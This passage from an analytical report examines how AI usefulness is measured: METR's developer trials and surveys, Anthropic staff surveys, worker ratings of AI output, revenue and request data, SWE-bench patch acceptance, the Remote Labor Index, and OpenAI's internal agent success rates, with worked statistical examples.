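Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. Finally, the tools were unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Several of these causes would be weaker in a new project or in unfamiliar code, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI slows programmers in general.

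Self-reports this inaccurate can still show the correct growth rate. The developers believed they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If that factor stayed the same, their reported speed would grow at the same rate as their real speed. Researchers would have to repeat both the trial and the questions with later models to find out whether the factor is stable.

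### Why the trial became harder to run

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

At face value, the original developers' speed with AI rose from 0.84 to 1.22 times their speed without it, a gain of 45%. But if the two estimates are independent and both intervals are at the 95% level, the gain could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

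METR considers the new data only very weak evidence for the size of the change, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

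This kind of selection can hide progress completely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. At first AI saves 10% on all of them, and the trial measures 10%. A year later, a better model does five of the tasks in one hour each and still saves 10% on the others. The true saving is now 50%, because the ten tasks take 50 hours instead of 100. But if the developer withholds from the trial the five tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures 10% again.

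The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he submitted neat, well-defined tasks and kept back important or daunting ones that he might have had to do without AI.

Agents also made it harder to measure how much time AI saves, because developers could start an agent on one task and work on another while they waited. If two two-hour tasks overlap completely, the developer finishes both in two hours, but a record of time per task still shows two hours for each. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but this method can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

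### Self-reported gains and the choice of tasks

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover more kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

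METR also asked how much AI multiplied value at three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The multiplier rises by 0.7 in the first year and 0.5 in the second. The extra value due to AI goes from 30% to 100% to 150%, so it more than triples and then grows by half. Growth slows by either measure, but respondents gave all three figures in one sitting, so they were recalling the first, giving an impression of the second and guessing the third.

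Some evidence suggests that the answers are too high. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

People can correctly report large gains in speed but smaller gains in value, because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. If AI doubles her speed at code changes, the same work takes six hours, so she is 1.33 times as fast at it. If she still splits her day equally, she produces four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours before, so she is 1.5 times as fast at her new work. Under standard economic assumptions,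 the gain in value lies between these two figures.

The next table extends METR's example to further doublings of her coding speed. It uses METR's illustrative formula for value, the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes.

| Speed at code changes | Speed-up on old tasks | Gain in value | Speed-up on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
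| 8 times | 1.78 | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 16 times | 1.88 | 4.00 | 8.5 |

The speed-up on old tasks levels off below 2 because the documents alone still take four hours. The speed-up on new tasks nearly doubles at each step. Value grows exponentially, but by 41% per step instead of 100%. The gain in value depends on how well code can substitute for documents. If every code change needs its own document, the gain equals the speed-up on old tasks and also levels off.

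Programmers who ask themselves how long today's work would have taken without AI are estimating the last column, which is the highest. METR uses "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they could have read from a table. A person can do a lot of this work quickly and gain little from it.

Counts of output have the same weakness. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that edit code alongside the developer raised the number of lines of code by 741%, a factor of 8.4. Pull requests (packages of changes submitted for review) rose by 65%, and software releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as testing and review. Anthropic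 has similarly reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies researchers' output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much its models help them. Todd reports a median answer of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a geometric mean of 4x for Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. According to The Indian Express, staff reported a 12x gain in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

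Going from 2 to 12 in eight months is a doubling about every three months. Few other measures of AI show such fast growth, but this one is among the least reliable. The polls used different averages and reached different people, and Infobae reports that staff put little effort into their latest answers. Todd quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that Mythos Preview raised labour productivity about 1.6 times, not 4. Todd calculates that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power.

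Anthropic has also used a staff survey as evidence of safety. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this evidence in detail.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that an employee who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%, and recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage. Employees also read in the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk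 level, which METR thought might nudge them towards lower answers.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research.

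Such broad answer options also distort trends. If employees' real estimates for successive models were 2%, 10%, 40% and 60%, the survey would record "unlikely" three times and then a sudden change. Todd reports that in a later survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The official result for Opus 4.6 was zero, but opinions may have changed much more gradually than these two results suggest.

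### Workers' ratings of AI output

Researchers can ask people to judge a piece of work instead of their own productivity. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), of the MIT FutureTech research group, did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, limited to those where a language model could plausibly save time. They had 41 models attempt realistic examples, and workers experienced in the job gave over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the result. A 7 meant the manager could use it without any edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's output, and a 9 that it was better.

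In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced usable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had risen to more than 70%. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. But the length of task that models complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend.

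Both figures describe the same ratings and are linked by the slope, which is how much success falls as tasks get longer. In the workers' ratings, the log-odds of success fall by only 0.27 when a task is ten times as long, and so by 0.08 when it is twice as long. The rise in success from 60% to 70% over 15 months raised the log-odds by 0.44, enough to offset more than five doublings of task length. In METR's original data the slope is four times as steep, at 1.08. With that slope, the same rise would offset only 1.4 doublings, or one every 11 months.

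The workers' ratings show faster progress than METR's tasks when measured by task length, but slower progress when measured by log-odds. METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months amounts to a gain of about 0.70 in log-odds over 15 months, compared with 0.44 for the workers' ratings. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates, because a nearly flat slope can turn a negligible improvement into a very short doubling time.

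Stricter standards of quality produce another reversal:

| Standard | Average success, all models | Failure rate halves every | Task length doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months |
| As good as an average worker | 50% | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months |

As the standard rises, progress looks slower by failure rate and faster by task length.

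The slope also matters for workers. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long with the slope in the workers' ratings, but on only 34% with METR's. With a steep slope, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. With a shallow slope, success rises slowly on tasks of every length at once, like a tide.

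The researchers tested several explanations for the difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope, and errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to account for the gap. The researchers think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks mostly have one right result, while office work often has many acceptable ones. The design of the study may also have made long tasks easier. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, so they never had to search through files, deal with colleagues or keep a project going for days. Success rates varied by field, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the tasks with a written component.

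### Requests and revenue

People's behaviour is harder to dismiss than their opinions. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) studied how often business customers used the company's large reasoning models, which it calls frontier models. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to these models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. If both grew exponentially, frontier requests doubled every four months and total requests every 15.

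Much of the growth in requests to frontier models must have come from customers switching from other models, because the frontier models' share of all requests rose 2.5-fold, such as from 20% to 50%. If their share started above 16%, requests to the other models fell. Switching is evidence that customers found the frontier models worth using, but a company can also cause it by changing prices, usage limits or the default model.

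OpenAI also compared usage with scores on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. It sorted the tasks into 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing, and looked at how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. Departments with larger gains tended to shift more of their requests to frontier models. The correlation was 0.34, which means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are weak evidence of any connection. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out much of what drives it.

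The number of requests can also fall as a model becomes more useful. If an old model needs three attempts to write a usable letter and a new one needs only one, requests fall by two-thirds even though the customer is better off.

Payment is a stronger signal because customers have to spend money. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Annualised rates can sound more dramatic than the sales behind them. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd thought that pace was unsustainable because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

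Revenue is the number of customers multiplied by how much each one uses and the price per unit, and only part of its growth reflects better models. If a company halves its price and customers double their use, revenue stays the same. If competitors offer similar models, the price may also stay far below what the product is worth to the buyer. For example, if an upgrade raises what an assistant saves a firm from $100 to $200 a month but the subscription stays at $20, the firm brings in no more revenue for the assistant's seller. Todd expects prices to be below value more often than above it, because free models compete with paid ones.

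The amount people would pay to keep a product is closer to its value, but they rarely have to show that they would pay it. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, since some respondents named more than their whole salary, and employers receive most of the benefit of their employees' tools. METR suggests actually taking the tools away from some people for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

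### Why reported usefulness lags or jumps

Users may hardly notice a large improvement if earlier models already met most of their needs. Suppose an office worker sends a model 100 requests a month, 90 easy ones that always succeed and ten hard ones that succeed 20% of the time. She is satisfied 92% of the time. A new model doubles the success rate on hard requests to 40%, but her satisfaction rises only to 94%. Encouraged, she starts sending 50 hard requests and 50 easy ones. Her satisfaction falls to 70%, although the model now completes 20 hard tasks a month for her instead of two.

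People expect more of models as the models improve. If they rate each release against what they expect, and each release improves on the last by the same amount, every release gets the same rating. Flat ratings are then compatible with steady progress, and falling ratings may mean only that progress has slowed. People can also value a tool more once they are used to it and would have to give it up. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

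Other improvements to a model are of little use until users trust it enough to stop checking its work, because checking takes time. Whether this makes total use jump depends on how widely users' standards differ. For example, 1,000 firms might each hand over their invoices to an AI once its error rate falls below the firm's own limit, with the error rate starting at 10% and halving every year. If the firms' limits are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10% and 0.1%, about 150 firms adopt the system each year. If 600 firms instead follow an insurer's rule that requires an error rate below 1%, and the other 400 have limits spread as before, about 60 adopt it in each of the first three years and 660 in the fourth.

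## Completing real work

A firm deciding whether to have an AI process its invoices needs to know how often the AI will finish the work. Researchers report this as a completion rate, the share of assigned tasks whose results a judge accepts. The judge can be a program that runs tests, an expert who compares the AI's work with a professional's, or the client or colleague who would have to use it. These judges often disagree, so the same AI's completion rate can be high with one and low with another.

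### Passing tests and being accepted

On SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a report of a problem in an open-source project and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and automated tests determine whether the patch passes. In ordinary work, the patch would go to a maintainer, a programmer who decides which changes to merge into the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

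METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. That seems fair, because in a small check of 27 problems it found only one where a valid patch had failed them. But the maintainers were inconsistent. When METR showed them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

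Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Tests don't detect faults of this second kind, so test scores don't rise when models correct them. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of patches that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63, although METR found that the quality of the code had improved.

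The evidence on trends is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and on one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the pass rate.

Whether test pass rates or acceptance rates are growing faster also depends on the metric. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that the pass rate averaged about 57% and rose by about 28 points a year, while adjusted acceptance averaged about 33% and rose by about 18 points a year. Relative to its own average, acceptance grew slightly faster, by 55% a year against 49%. In log-odds it grew more slowly, by about 0.8 a year against 1.1. The study is therefore good evidence that tests overstate how much code is ready to use, but it doesn't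 establish whether the overstatement is growing.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a review, and METR expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests may also reject a solution that works, because programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular change.

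### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most jobs have no automatic tests, so benchmarks of office and creative work rely on human judges. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-5.4 scored 83%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model in March 2026. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, also compares an AI's work with a professional's. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, succeeded on only 6.3% of the index's projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

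| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields |
| Judge | Experts who compare two pieces of work | Evaluators who ask whether a paying client would accept the AI's work |
| Success | The model's work wins or ties | The AI's work is at least as good as the professional's |
| Results in 2026 | GPT-5.4: 83% | GPT-5.5: 6.3%; Claude Opus 4.8: 8.3%; Claude Fable 5: 15.8% |

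Both benchmarks count a tie as a success, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. A freelance project on the Remote Labor Index may require an animated advertisement timed to a voice recording, or a 3D model of a ring with realistic pictures of it. The AI has to operate professional software and hand over a complete set of files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But they describe the tasks as well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

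The median freelance project takes 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the totals for the whole set as over 6,000 hours and more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. A minority of large projects therefore accounts for much of the money. Because the index counts every project equally, an AI that could do only the small ones would automate a larger share of the projects than of the value.

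When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%). In under eight months, the number of successes grew by a factor of 6.3, while the number of failures fell by only 14%, from 234 to 202. This is a large change for a client looking for projects that AI can take over, but a client who picks a project at random still has to hire a person about five times out of six.

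Some of that gain came from the way the evaluators ran the models. The latest agents had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for every model except Fable 5, which had $150 because of its higher prices. The Center for AI Safety wants to measure what a model can do under good conditions, which is reasonable, but a trend line through results from different set-ups reflects improvements in both the models and the set-ups.

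The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. It built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and adjusted it to match the evaluators' average of 3.3% on four older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. Opus 4.8 therefore scored about six times the older models' average according to the automated judge, but only 2.5 times according to the human evaluators.

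The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but anyone who used it to measure the rate of progress would have seen more than twice the real increase. One project suggests why the judge overstated progress. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine it, and today's agents are still poor at operating such software. The problem is milder in GDPval, where the automated grader agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

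A time horizon can't summarise these results, because success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly. An AI may fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take the person hours. Mertens and colleagues found a similar, nearly flat relation between length and success in the ratings they collected from workers.

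Giving partial credit also changes how fast AI appears to progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against a list of requirements for work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. If a typical task had ten independent requirements, all of them essential, a model that met each one 65% of the time would finish about 1% of its tasks. Raising that to 90% would let it finish 35%. Staff who can fill in what is missing benefit from the early improvements, but a manager who wants to delegate the whole task would see almost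 no benefit until the model met each requirement much more reliably.

### The expenditure horizon

None of these completion rates accounts for the cost of the work. In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as a way to calculate when AI agents become more expensive than people. The idea follows from an April paper by METR's Tom Cunningham (2026), *Expenditure on Agents*, which observes that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. Spending on agents therefore buys a lot at first and then very little, while spending on people keeps producing results for longer.

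In an invented example, a firm wants a program to run faster. An agent achieves a 20% improvement for $50, but only 22% for $5,000. An engineer achieves 10% for $1,000, 22% for $5,000 and 30% for $10,000. The agent achieves more than the engineer on any budget below $5,000 and less on any budget above it, so $5,000 is the agent's expenditure horizon. Halving the agent's price would hardly raise the horizon, because spending more on the agent yields little further improvement. A model that kept finding improvements as spending increased would raise it much more.

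Redwood Research similarly finds that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. Computing bills have gone up because models attempt longer work. METR's paper leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out too late to be included. Anthropic says that Opus 5 matches earlier performance with 26% fewer steps on average, so the published horizons may already be out of date.

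### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

The most detailed public record of AI on real assignments comes from OpenAI, which published figures in September and November 2026 on its researchers' use of coding agents. The tasks came from the researchers' work rather than from a benchmark. According to the September report, an AI agent read the records of each session, judged whether the work had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed. The November report gives the following results for March and October, and the last four columns restate them.

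| Human time | Success rate | Gain | Successes multiplied by | Failures fell by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% | 23 points | 2.0 | 30% | 2.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% | 22 points | 2.7 | 25% | 3.6 |

The odds of success on the shorter tasks rose from 0.30 (23:77) to 0.85 (46:54). Progress was faster on the longer tasks when measured by successes or odds, but faster on the shorter tasks when measured by failures. Successes are more useful for a researcher who wants to know how much more work she can hand over to agents, while failures are more useful for a colleague who has to fix the agents' failed work. Failures are still more common than successes in both groups of tasks.

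The definition of success matters as much as the arithmetic. In the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeed on 60% of tasks but need help with half of those, their autonomous success rate is 30%. Anthropic uses another definition. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. None of the work Anthropic measured ran without people. Because the definitions differ, the 26% and 46% figures are not comparable.

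OpenAI's September analysis also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If there were 46 clear successes, 54 clear failures and 50 uncertain sessions, the published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. A change in the number of uncertain sessions could look like a change in the agents' performance.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could affect the overall success rate because success varies widely by type of work. OpenAI gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents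 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

A shift towards easier tasks could produce the whole improvement in an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the easy share rises from 20% to 60%, its overall success rate rises from 22% to 46% without any change in the agent. The overall rate can also fall when agents improve. Suppose a better agent replaces this one and succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers trust it with more hard tasks, and the easy share falls from 60% to 20%, the overall rate drops from 46% to 32%.

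There is evidence of shifts toward both easier and harder tasks at OpenAI. Between January and August, the use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work on which agents succeed most often. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting the tasks by length removes some of the effect of these harder tasks, but little of the effect of the easier ones. OpenAI could largely separate the agents' improvement from changes in the mix by calculating each month's success rate with a fixed mix of tasks, for example by applying March's proportions to October's results. Until then, the doubling from 23% to 46% is an upper estimate of the agents' improvement if the mix became easier, and a lower one if it became harder.

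The two reports contain several other measures, each open to a different distortion:

| Measure | Result | What it measures | Effect of a change in delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | From 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, May to October | How much work agents attempt | Longer or more speculative jobs raise it even if they fail |
| Spending at list prices | From $1,500 to $2,400 a day for the median researcher, September to October | Amount of use times price | Jobs that need costlier models or more attempts raise it |
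| Internal capabilities index | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | Performance on benchmarks | None directly, but the choice of benchmarks matters |
| Staff survey | 40% of headcount given up to keep agents for three months | Value as staff see it | Work that people take on only because agents make it easy may count as valuable |

Running time grew the fastest, rising 11-fold in five months, which is a doubling about every six weeks. Much of the rise came from running agents side by side. By mid-October, over two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and more than one in ten had run at least 16. Sixteen agents that try slightly different versions of the same idea use 16 times the hours of one agent and may produce a single result. A faster agent would also need fewer hours for the same work. The two reports count agent days differently. The September figure is 3.1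 per day of human labour, while Infobae gives the November figure as 5.7 per calendar day, which would be about eight per working day in a five-day week.

Spending is in one respect a better sign of usefulness, since OpenAI could have used the same computing power for experiments. But the dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay, not what the work cost OpenAI, and researchers do not pay the bill. Daily use at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 in September to $23,000 in October. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. Their use did rise from about 7 times the median to nearly 10 times over that period, but it had been about 12 times the median in mid-August, when the two amounts were a little over $7,000 and $600.

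The index measures the results of research rather than its inputs, and it shows far less change. OpenAI's figure is 16.4 points a year, 1.2 times the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own index since late 2024. At about five points per doubling of the time horizon, these rates correspond to doubling times of 111 and 130 days. TechRadar cautions that the two indexes combine different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's own version than on the original.

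An 11-fold rise in agent hours is compatible with such a modest difference. The extra hours came mostly after May, and a model has to finish training before it can raise the index, so any effect may not have appeared yet. Other steps in the research may also limit the effect. OpenAI says the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that computing power also limits progress. People also still supplied the central ideas. Researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, though some who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

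In the survey, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, and output is proportional to headcount, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is a large effect, but far smaller than 5.7 extra workers per researcher would have. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

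These answers are hypothetical, and developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The question also covers only three months, when losing familiar tools would disrupt a team's work. The survey gives the value at a single date, so it can't show a rate of growth until OpenAI repeats it.

### Nine and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such company data to argue that popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons converted from the models' index scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overshoots by a factor of more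 than 100. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected in the charts.

OpenAI describes the same agents very differently. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both descriptions can be accurate because they use different standards. OpenAI's definition allows human guidance and sets no success rate, while Naam considers what an agent will finish alone four times out of five.

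Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam acknowledges this and says familiarity may make as much as a tenfold difference. A tenfold correction would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold, or from 22 months of progress at METR's rate to about seven. The full correction applies only if the AI that estimated the durations did so for an insider.

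Naam's figure for the charts is also an extrapolation. The rule of five index points per doubling comes from models that METR had tested, and he applies it to newer ones. If the index rated those newer models five points too high, the predicted length would be double the correct one. On METR's chart, Naam puts the measured 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, while METR's data file gives 3.1 hours for an early version. Four hours is only 15 times the length he finds at OpenAI, and the difference between insiders and outsiders could account for most of that gap. But OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos Preview, so a measured horizon for them would probably show a larger gap.

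Real requests can also be impossible to fulfil. A researcher may leave out a necessary detail, ask for something that can't work, or give an agent a broken tool. If 15% of requests are impossible, a perfect agent would succeed 85% of the time, and an agent with a measured success rate of 80% would complete 94% of the feasible tasks. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach an 80% success rate, even on the shortest tasks. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such problems and found that his conclusions hardly changed.

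There is no human success rate for the same requests. In METR's study of patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had previously merged. By that standard, people would have no 80% horizon, even though the average patch changed only about 17 lines.

Random errors in the estimated durations flatten the curve of success rate against duration and shorten the 80% horizon, even if the estimates are too high as often as too low. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. If the AI that estimates durations mislabels one task in five of each length as the other, the agent's success rate will be 72% in the group labelled one hour and 48% in the group labelled four hours. The agent will then appear to fall short of 80% at one hour.

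The 80% point is also hard to estimate from broad groups of tasks when most of them have success rates well below 80%. The next table gives the results of fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two groups, using each group's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as its typical task length.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
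| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a fall of 0.46 for each doubling of length. At that rate, the success rate would reach 80% (log-odds of 1.39) for tasks 3.4 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or about 16 minutes. This happens to match Naam's figure for OpenAI, although Naam allowed for flawed requests and this calculation doesn't. If 15% of requests were impossible, the same calculation would give 34 minutes.

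The estimate is fragile because it extends the curve far beyond the two groups. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 38% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be about 6 minutes. At 32%, it would be about 28 minutes. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data and would stay between 2 and 2.3 hours in both cases. Results for tasks of under half an hour would improve the 80% estimate far more than any choice of curve.

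Naam's claim about growth is weaker than his claim about the present level. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, horizons should have roughly tripled between March and October. The implied 50% horizon at OpenAI rose 2.6-fold, close to that pace, while the implied 80% horizon rose by less than a third. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and limited the rise in the 80% horizon. But the same thing would have happened if people had begun delegating more of the work that agents do well, mainly among the longer tasks. Changing the March or October results by a few points could also turn the small rise in the 80% horizon into a fall or a fourfold increase.

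## Arguments that progress is exponential or levelling off

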